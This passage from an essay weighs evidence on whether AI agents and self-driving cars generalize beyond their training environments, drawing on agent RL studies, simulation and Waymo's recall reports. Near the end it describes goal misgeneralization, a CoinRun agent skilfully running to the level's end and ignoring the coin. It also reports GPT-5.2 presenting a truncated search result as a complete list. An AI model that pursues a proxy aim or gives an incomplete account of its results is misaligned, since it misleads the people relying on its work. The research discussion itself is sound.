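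By this definition, the company's October threshold is not a new environment unless the software starts rejecting invoices sent the old way. The agent has the same commands and gets the same replies, and only the right decision changes. An agent could practice in thousands of environments and still miss this change.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train each small model in one of five text environments, then tested it in the other four. WebShop is a simulated online store, and TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft. In SearchQA the agent answers questions with a search engine, in AlfWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid of rooms. The table gives average scores, in percent, for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights.

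| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training added an average of 41 points in the environment where it took place and 3.4 points in the others. The gap was widest for AlfWorld, with 65.4 points compared with 3.1.

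The average change is small, but some individual scores rose or fell sharply. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained model tended to paste a shopper's whole request into the search bar, and SearchQA training taught it to search for the key details. BabyAI training cut the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the WebShop score of a model with 3 billion weights from 15.3 to 28.4.

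Transfer within an environment was far stronger. Training the larger model on only the easier half of WebShop's tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Xi and colleagues also trained agents in one environment after another, and the agents mostly kept what they had learned. An agent that moved from WebShop to TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than the agent trained only there, while its WebShop score fell from 86.5 to 86.3. Some moves caused larger drops. An agent that moved from TextCraft to SearchQA lost 9 points in TextCraft. Agents that trained in all five environments in turn scored about the same as an agent trained on a random mixture of the five.

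An agent can therefore train in one environment after another and keep most of what it learned earlier, but this doesn't prepare it for an environment it hasn't seen. After training in two environments, the agent gained an average of 3.8 points in the three it hadn't trained in, based on the published scores for all 20 ordered pairs. After a single environment, the gain was 3.4. The second environment added only 0.4 points, though the effect of training in thousands may be different.

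### Which environments transfer best?

Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) got a more discouraging result in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They used Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target). They took the version of the model that could attempt all four, trained it in each environment separately, and tested it in the other three. All 12 scores fell. For example, training in ALFWorld cut the SciWorld score from 18.0% to 10.0%. The two studies used different models, starting points and environments, so it is not very surprising that a small average effect was positive in one and negative in the other.

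Every score fell, but training on SciWorld did the least harm, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues identified two properties that could explain this order. The first is how much the agent has to read at each step. ALFWorld's descriptions averaged 1,572 characters, about half as long as the others'. The second is how much planning the tasks need, which they estimated from the length of the agent's attempts, capped at 50 steps. WebShop attempts averaged 34 steps, and the rest averaged between 42 and 44.

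Realism did not explain how the training environments ranked. The agent trained on Sokoban, a box puzzle, scored 13.0% in SciWorld, while the one trained in ALFWorld scored 10.0%, even though ALFWorld's chores look much more like SciWorld's laboratory work.

Four environments are too few to separate one property from another, and 42 steps is hardly different from 44. Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative and followed it with an experiment. In half of the training runs, they padded the agent's observations with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue or that a monitor is showing a shopping page. Training in WebShop lowered the average score in the other three environments from 18.0% to 13.3% without the padding, but only to 17.7% with it. The padding recovered only about a sixth of the loss from training in ALFWorld and a third of the loss from Sokoban, but it takes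 almost no effort to add. A mock company whose database holds only the invoice the agent needs is probably a poor place to train, because the agent never has to ignore anything.

### Building skills in can weaken others

The version of Llama that could attempt all four environments was one that Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned on runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. Developers do something similar on a larger scale in *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that concentrates on chosen subjects.

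The extra stage helped the model keep its skills in the domains the stage covered. When the researchers then trained on Sokoban, a model without the stage lost 56% of its WebShop score, and the model with it lost 11%. After training in WebShop, the corresponding losses in ALFWorld were 58% and 22%. The WebShop and ALFWorld runs in the mix came from the model itself and included failures, so seeing how an environment responds was apparently enough to make the skill last.

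Results were worse on Sokoban, which was not in the mix. Training in WebShop barely changed the first model's Sokoban score, from 12.5% to 12.8%, but cut the second model's from 14.1% to 9.0%. Training in ALFWorld produced the same pattern.

This complicates the argument for building skills in once. Training an agent on browsers and spreadsheets may make it easier for the agent to lose skills that the developer left out of the training. Sokoban was the only domain left out in this study, so the size of the effect in other domains is uncertain. Liu and colleagues advise keeping the training mix as broad as possible when nobody knows where the agent will work. They also found that letting the model reason step by step during training helped preserve its abilities in other domains, even where it didn't raise the score in the training domains.

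### What happens with many environments?

Mechanize's forecast is about thousands of environments, and a few projects have reached that scale. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) assembled 292,092 tasks on 127,645 real websites for agents that look at screenshots and click, type and scroll. They tested on 1,167 other websites and removed every training task on those sites. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights from 26.2% to 42.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5, without this training, completed 29.8% of a sample of the same tasks.

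It would be easy to credit the whole gain to the variety of websites, but Bai and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

| Training set-up | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of the subject areas removed, mostly harder tasks | 31.0% |
| All subject areas, mostly harder tasks | 34.5% |
| Easy tasks only | 36.9% |
| Tasks drawn at random from the full set | 38.2% |
| The same, with fewer steps allowed per task | 42.9% |

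Restoring the missing subject areas added 3.5 points. A tighter limit on steps added more, though it showed the agent nothing new. Bai and colleagues suggest that the limit stopped the agent from learning long, wandering routes to success. All of these set-ups also used two general fixes: the agent kept a written memory of what it had found, and training ignored any step that left the screen unchanged, so the agent learned not to keep clicking a button that did nothing.

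Training on websites also carries over more easily than training in AlfWorld because the agent still clicks, types and scrolls on a new website, and most online stores put the search bar in much the same place. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, much of WebGym's variety is closer to new tasks than to new environments.

*Agent-World* (2026) varied the number of tool-use environments from none to 1,978, and the average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The score rose most between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, then more slowly. A survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, had already named diminishing returns from simply adding varied environments as a central problem.

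How quickly do the returns diminish? Measurements by He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give an estimate for models with 4 to 14 billion weights. If p is the success rate on held-out tasks, their loss is L = −log p, and they fit

L − L_∞ = K × D^(−α),

where D is the amount of one ingredient, K is a constant and L_∞ is the loss that remains however much of that ingredient the developer adds. A larger α means faster progress.

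| What the developer adds | α | Increase needed to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| New worlds, such as an unfamiliar app, website or code repository | 0.44 | 5 times |
| New tools or rules within a world | 0.28 | 12 times |
| New tasks | 0.26 | 14 times |
| More attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 550 times |

The last column is calculated from 2^(1/α). The study varied each ingredient over a 32-fold range, so the 550 is an extrapolation. The exponent for new worlds is close to the 0.5 in the square-root pattern for the missing mass, where ten times the data left about a third of the gap. The similarity may be a coincidence, but a developer who builds mock companies to cover unfamiliar ones can expect similarly slow progress. Adding tasks helped almost not at all when there were few environments.

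Researchers at Apple reached a similar ranking with imitation in place of reinforcement learning. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, had a language model write 64 apps with 10,472 tools between them, and then generated 458,752 tasks. A stronger model solved the tasks, and the researchers trained 849 smaller models on different selections of its solutions. Each selection contained

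N = A × T × S

tasks, for A apps, T instructions per app and S versions of the database per instruction. As N grew, it paid to spend more of it on new apps and new databases and less on new instructions. A formula that took account of the mix predicted the scores of the largest runs with an average error of 0.03 on a normalized scale. A formula that counted only tasks was off by 0.17. Filling the databases with irrelevant records also helped more as the budget grew, which fits the padding result at Meta.

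Training in more environments does not always help an agent generalize, though. *RIVER*, the training recipe in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), discards low-quality environments. Agents generalized better after training on fewer than 30% of an existing collection than after training on all of it. According to the paper, pretraining and fine-tuning supply the basic skills, and reinforcement learning mainly teaches the agent when to use each one.

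Developers can also vary the harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that projects that increase the number of tasks and environments often keep the same harness. An agent could come to depend on that harness, as the BabyAI agent seems to have depended on its list of actions.

### One detailed company

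Surge AI, which also makes training environments, instead modelled one company in detail. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional seller of computer parts, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including those for customers, orders and warranties. Experts wrote the tasks and scoring criteria. The environment includes some of the mess of real business data, such as conflicting timestamps and search results cut off at a limit without notice.

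That last detail led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to give an incomplete answer. When asked for every November order of one product, it ran a search that returns at most ten results, got ten, the earliest from November 18, and reported them as the full list. An invoice agent that did this while checking for duplicate bills could miss some at any company, so the habit of requesting the next page is worth learning in any training environment.

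Surge AI trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 tasks, going through them once. The share of held-out CoreCraft tasks it completed rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on outside tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calling several functions at once (BFCL Parallel) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer service for another retailer (τ²-Bench Retail) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
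| Long tasks across 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most interesting of these because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with selling computer parts. The share of tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. After training, it was still weak in some areas, such as tasks involving the note-taking app Notion, of which it solved 8%.

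Surge AI's model gained more than half as much on Toolathlon as in its training environment, whereas Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model gained about a twelfth as much in other environments as in the one it trained in. Large models may well transfer better, but Surge AI's outside tests also resemble its training more than a shopping site resembles a grid of rooms, so we can't separate the two explanations from this comparison.

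Mehta and colleagues credit their results to the quality, diversity and realism of their environment. They did not train on a cheaper or less realistic version, so their results can't show which of these mattered. Liu and colleagues' box puzzle gives some reason to doubt that realism did, and so does *Rufus-Air* (2026). Its developers trained a model on about 2,000 tasks from a collection of 1,000 synthetic environments and gained 9.8 points on the same retail test, compared with Surge AI's 7.4. The models and starting points were different, but a developer evidently doesn't need a handcrafted company to get a gain of this size.

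### Learning how to find out

Training in these environments could teach an agent to look up a particular company's approval threshold, but not what the threshold is. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) tests this kind of learning more cleanly than most studies. It trained search agents in one fictional world, then tested them in others that shared no facts with the training world, including one ten times as large. The agents scored about as well in the new worlds as in the old one, and the Qwen2.5 agents searched more often when a question needed more steps. Remembering answers could not have helped in the new worlds, so the agents had learned how to search.

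This is the best evidence here for Mechanize's side, since the agents started out knowing nothing about the new world and found what they needed. However, the new worlds kept the same kind of search tool. When Xi and colleagues tested an agent on SearchQA that had trained in AlfWorld instead, it kept sending nearly the same query and getting the same useless results. The agent trained in SearchQA made its queries more specific until it found the answer.

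Looking something up also requires that somebody has written it down. The October rule was in the company's knowledge base, where an agent with the right habits could have found it on its first day. The biologist's sense of what a macrophage looks like on her lab's slides is probably not written anywhere. An agent would have to learn it from her examples or corrections and retain it. Patel's argument is strongest for this kind of unwritten knowledge, and Mechanize's for knowledge in files the agent can search.

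### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Patel's other example is housework. People can learn to steer today's robots through useful chores with very little training, so he concludes that the hardware is good enough but that robots can't learn the way people do. Developers therefore have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

Training in some homes carries over to others. *π0.5* (2025) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence that takes camera images and an instruction and produces a robot's movements. The company tested it on two types of robot in three real homes that were not in the training data. In each home, the robots consistently succeeded at putting items in drawers, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink, even though the objects and furniture were unfamiliar.

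Even if the three homes were a random sample and the robot worked in all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate across homes would still be 63%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 homes without a failure.

A new kitchen is a bit like a new website. The layout and objects change, but the robot's arms and the laws of physics stay the same, and people nearly everywhere keep dishes near the sink. The robot encounters another layout in each additional home, whereas more demonstrations in one kitchen repeat familiar tasks. Developers therefore have good reason to train robots in many homes, even if this supports Patel's complaint that a person wouldn't need such training.

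Transfer can fail even when the physics stays the same. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) suspected, as Sutton would, that models need to act in a world to understand how it works. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, they used reinforcement learning in a simulated environment to train models that process both images and text. The models got better at the task they practiced but did not reliably improve on related tasks, even when those looked similar and followed the same physical principles. Models that learned through interaction generalized no better than models that learned from examples.

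### What small models show about large ones

Most of these studies used models with 3 to 14 billion weights, because changing one ingredient at a time requires training dozens or hundreds of models. Small models are good for such comparisons but much less reliable as a guide to how far the strongest models generalize. Before any warm-up, Meta's Llama model had a success rate near zero in two of its four environments, so much of what it learned there was probably basic competence that a frontier model already has. A model that starts out competent has less to gain from training in one environment, and perhaps less to lose in others. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, going from 3 to 7 billion weights made almost no difference to average transfer (3.3 points against 3.4), but that increase is tiny compared with the gap to a frontier model.

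Direct evidence about frontier models is scarce. DeepSeek-AI says its recent gains came from larger and more varied synthetic tasks and environments. This is encouraging for Mechanize, but the claim is about overall performance, not performance in environments unlike those in training.

*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested models from late 2026 on existing benchmarks made harder by adding dependencies and the work needed to satisfy them. Success rates fell in all 18 comparisons. On Claw-Eval-Live, Claude Opus 5 fell from 86.7% to 28.6%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 82.9% to 5.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, success rates fell by 42 to 47 points.

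Task length alone could produce these drops, even though they look like a failure to generalize. If a model completes one piece of work 86.7% of the time and a harder task consists of nine such pieces in a row, it finishes the whole task 0.867^9, or about 28%, of the time, even if every piece is familiar. The benchmark made tasks harder without isolating what was new about them. Bai and colleagues' comparison would be more informative at this scale. A laboratory could retrain a frontier model without a whole class of environments, then test it on that class.

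## Can simulation supply the situations that records lack?

A mock company is a simple simulator, a program that takes an agent's action and computes what happens next. Simulators for cars and robots must also compute how things move, what the sensors would pick up and how people nearby would react. If a simulator gets all this right, engineers can produce situations that their records lack as often as they like.

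### What a simulator adds

Suppose a child runs into the road once in every 100,000 drives. A million recorded drives would contain about ten examples. In a simulator, engineers can put a child in every tenth drive and get 100,000 examples from the same number of drives. They can also rerun a single moment with the agent braking in one run and swerving in the next, whereas a log shows only what the driver did. The agent can practice recovering from its own mistakes without putting anyone at risk.

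Making rare situations common has a side effect. Suppose one wet patch in 1,000 is deep enough to trap a car, and that water hides the lane markings in 90% of deep patches and 5% of shallow ones. On real roads, a patch that hides the markings is then deep only 1.8% of the time. If half the patches in the simulator are deep, the figure there is 95%, and a car that learns this will stop for about 55 harmless puddles for every real flood. Engineers can correct the bias by giving each simulated example a weight of

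p(s) / q(s),

where p(s) is how often the situation occurs in reality and q(s) how often it occurs in the simulator. But they need real records to estimate p(s).

### Domain randomization

Nobody knows the exact friction of every road or the weight of every cup. Domain randomization therefore draws such settings at random for each simulated run, from a range wide enough to include the real values. An agent that copes with the whole range should then cope with real conditions too.

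A short calculation shows how far this holds. Suppose that after training the agent falls short of the best possible score by δ on average across the simulated worlds, and that a share w of those worlds behave just like the real one. The shortfall can't be negative in any world, so

shortfall in reality ≤ δ / w.

If δ is 1% and one simulated world in 20 is realistic, the agent loses at most 20% in reality. If engineers randomize ten settings independently and each lands close enough to its real value half the time, only one world in 1,024 is realistic and the bound guarantees nothing. Widening the range makes it more likely to include reality but lowers w, the share of simulated worlds that are realistic. If reality lies outside the range, w is zero. Agents often do much better than this worst case, because what they learn in one simulated world helps in others.

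The agent also has to act well without being told which world it is in. Sometimes one cautious behavior works in every world, such as driving slowly on any road that might be icy. Otherwise the agent needs memory, as in Simchowitz and colleagues' example with the unknown sign ξ, where no fixed correction works for both signs. An agent that practices with both signs can learn to infer the sign from what happens after a small deviation and correct accordingly.

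Jeen ran a test of this kind on three simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a four-legged robot. The training data came from versions with 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal mass and damping. At the normal values, inside that range, an agent without memory matched a reference agent on two of the three bodies. At twice the normal values, outside the range, it did worse than the reference agent on all three. An agent with memory did about as well or better in every case, and at the doubled values it slightly beat the reference agent on two bodies. Jeen suspects that the reference agent's data were poor there, so that result is weak evidence that memory lets an agent handle values outside its training range.

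### How simulators go wrong

If a simulated road has too much grip, the agent learns to take corners too fast. Training by reward makes such errors worse, because it strengthens whatever scores well, including actions that work only because of a simulator mistake. Randomizing the grip helps if the range includes the real value, but it doesn't make up for anything else the simulator leaves out, such as tire wear.

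Randomization also covers only what somebody thought to vary. A simulator might vary the rain, the lighting and the number of pedestrians, but never include a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

People are even harder to simulate. The simplest method is to replay recorded traffic, but recorded drivers don't react to the agent. If the agent brakes earlier than the original car did, the car behind follows its recorded path and drives into it. Engineers can replace the recordings with policies that imitate human drivers, but these can drift into strange behavior, like any policy trained by imitation. And if the simulated drivers always give way, the agent will learn to cut in front of them.

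### A small program and a big world

On the Sequoia Capital podcast, interviewer Sonya Huang asked Sutton whether synthetic data is the kind of general, computation-based method that the bitter lesson favors. He said no and called it "a big mistake." He argued that the program generating the data will be small, so its world will be small and wrong. It won't include the wear in a particular robot's motors, and it certainly can't reproduce what is going on in another person's mind.

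Rule 110, which Kumar and colleagues use as their big world, is a tiny program, so the point about little programs is weaker than it sounds. The difficulty is making a simulated world complicated in the same way as the real one.

How much an agent needs to know about people's thoughts depends on its task. In his conversation with investors, Sutton mostly needed to know what they were thinking. A self-driving car only needs to predict what a pedestrian might do in the next few seconds, and a simulator can make pedestrians wait, walk and suddenly turn back without modeling why they do it.

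Javed objected that synthetic data require human labor. He asked who decides which synthetic data are good, since anyone can write a program that produces harmful data in bulk. Huang suggested that developers can use the loss curve to see which dataset improves the model. Javed replied that somebody still has to generate the candidates, and asked what would happen if all the engineers went on vacation. A company that wants a drone to navigate by echolocation, like a bat, would first have to hire experts to work out what the right data look like, and data from 50 other universes would not help. A drone that learned from its own flights would not need those experts.

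Huang offered self-driving cars as a counterexample. As she understood it, many of the newest companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust their systems to the real world, with great success. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build those simulators, and whether the only problems worth solving are those a company can hire a large team to work on. He said the engineers had presumably built a simulator, trained in it, found that the result didn't work well enough on the road, and repaired the simulator, probably several times. In his view, people were learning from the real world for the agent, and the agent could do this itself. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen once the car is on the road.

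Neither of them rejects simulation as such. Javed said that agents should learn from simulators "they make themselves." An agent would learn a model of its world from experience, practice in that model, and correct it whenever a prediction failed. By contrast, a simulator that people maintain improves only when someone notices an error.

### An agent that learns its own simulator

Jeen built something close to this for heating and cooling. Modeling a building in the standard software can take an expert months. Jeen's agent, PEARL, instead spends three hours testing the equipment and learns a model that predicts how the building will respond. It plans with that model and updates it every day for a year. The table compares its emissions, in tonnes of carbon dioxide, with those of a conventional rule-based controller and of an agent that had trained for ten simulated years in the same building.

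| Building | Rule-based controller | PEARL | Ten years of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed use | 68.09 | 46.67 | 45.49 |
| Offices | 9.61 | 10.45 | 8.08 |
| Seminar center | 19.74 | 20.02 | 19.75 |

In the mixed-use building, PEARL nearly matched the agent that had practiced, without anyone building a simulator first. In the offices, it emitted 29% more than that agent and did worse than the simple controller. The test buildings were simulations, so the agent with ten years of practice didn't have to adapt from simulation to reality. Its lead would probably be smaller in a real building.

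This supports Javed for systems where experiments do little harm, as with a few hours of odd temperatures. But Jeen warns that learned simulators can be badly wrong outside the data they learned from. A car that has never been in a flood has no experience of what deep water does, and driving into it to find out may destroy the car.

### Waymo's generated worlds

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest test of whether developers can cover driving situations in advance. It had 4,488 cars by late November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In May, it was providing over half a million trips a week (WPXI, 2026, *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads*). It operates in 15 metropolitan areas and says it has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries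 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The Los Angeles Times also analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

In February, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and that its software had driven billions more in simulation. The real miles are enough to compare injury rates but, by Kalra and Paddock's calculation, too few to establish the death rate. Waymo gave these figures when it announced the Waymo World Model, a network that generates the camera and lidar (laser distance sensor) data a car would record while driving through an invented scene.

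Most driving simulators that learn from data use only a company's own road data, so they have the same gaps as that data. Waymo started with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model already trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar readings. Engineers can therefore generate scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, including a tornado, an elephant in the road, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. They can also change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the traffic, or replay a real drive with the car taking a different route. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings fail if the new route is too far from the original, because the recordings don't show what the car would see from there. Quality is still harder to maintain the longer a simulation runs.

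The World Model partly addresses Sutton's objection, because its simulated world comes from videos of the real world rather than from a little program. But the announcement mostly describes how realistic the scenes look. It gives no figures on whether practice in them improved the cars' driving.

### Floods

On April 20, 2026, two months after Waymo showed its flooded cul-de-sac, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. WPXI reports that floodwater from a creek in San Antonio swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later.

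The car had detected the flood but lacked the right response to deep water on a faster road. Generating a realistic flood doesn't supply that response, because someone still has to decide that driving into the water counts as a failure and test the car at 40 mph as well as in a cul-de-sac. The simulated water would also need to push a car the way real water does, and a network could get that wrong even if its pictures were perfect.

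On the same day, as an interim fix, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive to avoid a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May. That month, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

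### Dark traffic signals

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's engineers had planned for dark traffic signals, which the cars treat as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. Self-driving cars generally stop when they are unsure (Fortune, 2025), so the waiting cars stopped at intersections and added to the congestion.

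Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the area affected by the December power outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that each lasted at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but just over 800 entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

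Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. If each question took a minute, they could answer 70 a minute. If 80 came in each minute, the backlog would grow by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and the next car to ask would wait more than four minutes. A simulation of one car at one dark traffic signal could not show this backlog, however realistic it was. The engineers would have had to simulate the whole fleet and the people answering its questions.

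Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Waymo's fix was to send the cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures, and city officials pressed it to hire more assistants.

### School buses

Stopping for a school bus is a standard part of driving, and Waymo's cars did stop. But according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), they sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The problem began with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes treat itself as blocking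 the bus and so drive on.

Waymo traced the first known case to September 22 and counted 12 police citations and no collisions. Between November 5 and 17, it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for the bus took priority. The problem arose because two reasonable rules came into conflict after engineers changed a third component, not because examples were lacking. The tests before release evidently missed the conflict.

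The Austin school district reported another violation on December 1, after the update, according to CBT News. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. So neither a human expert on call nor a record of what nearby drivers did would have given the car the right action.

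### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks have been Waymo's most persistent problem. In April and May 2026, its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix, and seven drove between cones marking a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had prioritized avoiding another hazard, or both.

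Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down near them. It also improved its handling of roadworks it knew about in advance. Freeway driving resumed on June 25. Rivers reports that Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In one of the eight, on November 5, three cars entered a construction zone together. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

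California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company stopped freeway rides everywhere. Waymo's latest recall has no final remedy yet, so the cars are staying off freeways as an interim fix. A second recall, for cars that didn't stay stopped when police signaled by hand, came after Waymo had corrected the software.

### What the case shows about covering driving in advance

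If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, preparation before deployment can make a car safer than a human driver in most of the situations it meets. The school-bus and closed-lane failures caused no collisions. However, a crash rate leaves out some kinds of harm, such as the ambulance's 40-minute wait.

The failures also involved surprisingly ordinary situations. Any driving instructor could have listed floods, power cuts, school buses and roadworks, so simulating tornadoes and elephants addresses a different problem. Several faults arose from how situations or rules combine, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A list of 100 conditions contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A simulator can run all of them, which is a strong argument for using one, but people still have to decide what the car should do in each.

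Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so a gap tends to show up in many cars at once, and one correction reaches the whole fleet. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on a single day, and seven did in the Bay Area a month later.

Javed was right that people make the repairs. Eight weeks passed between the first known school-bus violation and the update of the last car, and the first freeway repair didn't last. But an agent that learned only from its own experience might not have corrected the school-bus error at all. Each car that passed a bus without hitting anyone reached its destination sooner, and its sensors would have picked up no sign of a mistake. The citations went to the company, so someone would have had to turn them into a reward for the agent to learn from them.

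Waymo responded to floods and freeways by limiting the situations its cars have to handle. This works if the company can predict the situation, as it can with a storm or scheduled roadworks, but a car already on the freeway has little warning of a police traffic break. The invoice agent's owner could do the same more easily, by sending every consulting bill to a clerk until the new threshold is in the agent's procedure.

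## How does a system behave where its training data left the answer open?

A company can send difficult invoices to a clerk only if it knows which ones are difficult, and its records may not show this. Suppose every bill above $50,000 in the old records came from a supplier with a Procurement flag, and flagged suppliers never sent smaller bills. An agent could learn to send large bills to Procurement, or to send flagged suppliers' bills there. Both rules fit every record and would pass any test on invoices from the same period, but only the second would send Procurement a $30,000 bill from a flagged supplier.

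Many policies can fit the training data equally well but act differently outside it, which researchers call *underspecification*. The data then don't determine what the system does in a new situation. For example, if each invoice has ten yes-or-no fields and goes to one of two desks, there are 1,024 possible combinations of fields. If the records contain 100 of them, 2^924 different rules (about 10^278) for choosing a desk fit the records perfectly. For any combination missing from the records, exactly half of those rules pick the wrong desk. A learner with no preference among the rules would therefore do no better than a coin toss on new combinations. Trained networks usually do much better, so they must favor some rules over others. That preference can come from the network's architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) or chance.

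### Fifty copies of one network

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much chance affects a trained model's behavior. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies got 75.9% right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On badly pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on damaged ones.

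The spread between copies matters more here than the fall in their average score. Some networks fail for a different reason, which retraining can't fix. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they suspected. Using the ink was the best strategy on the training images, so any copy would tend to learn it. With underspecification, by contrast, a copy that has learned the right rule scores as well as the others, so the scores can't be used to identify it.

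A company could check whether training data left an agent's decisions on unusual invoices open by repeating the fine-tuning with several random seeds and comparing what the copies decide. D'Amour and colleagues found that results varied widely even among models that shared one pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning.

### Running past the coin

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may stop acting competently. It might call a tool that doesn't exist, or get stuck in a loop, as agents trained by imitation sometimes do after drifting away from their demonstrations. Or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong aim, which is harder to notice because each step looks sensible. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this second failure.

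The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only reward. The game generates a different layout for each level, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so running right earned the same reward as going for the coin. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

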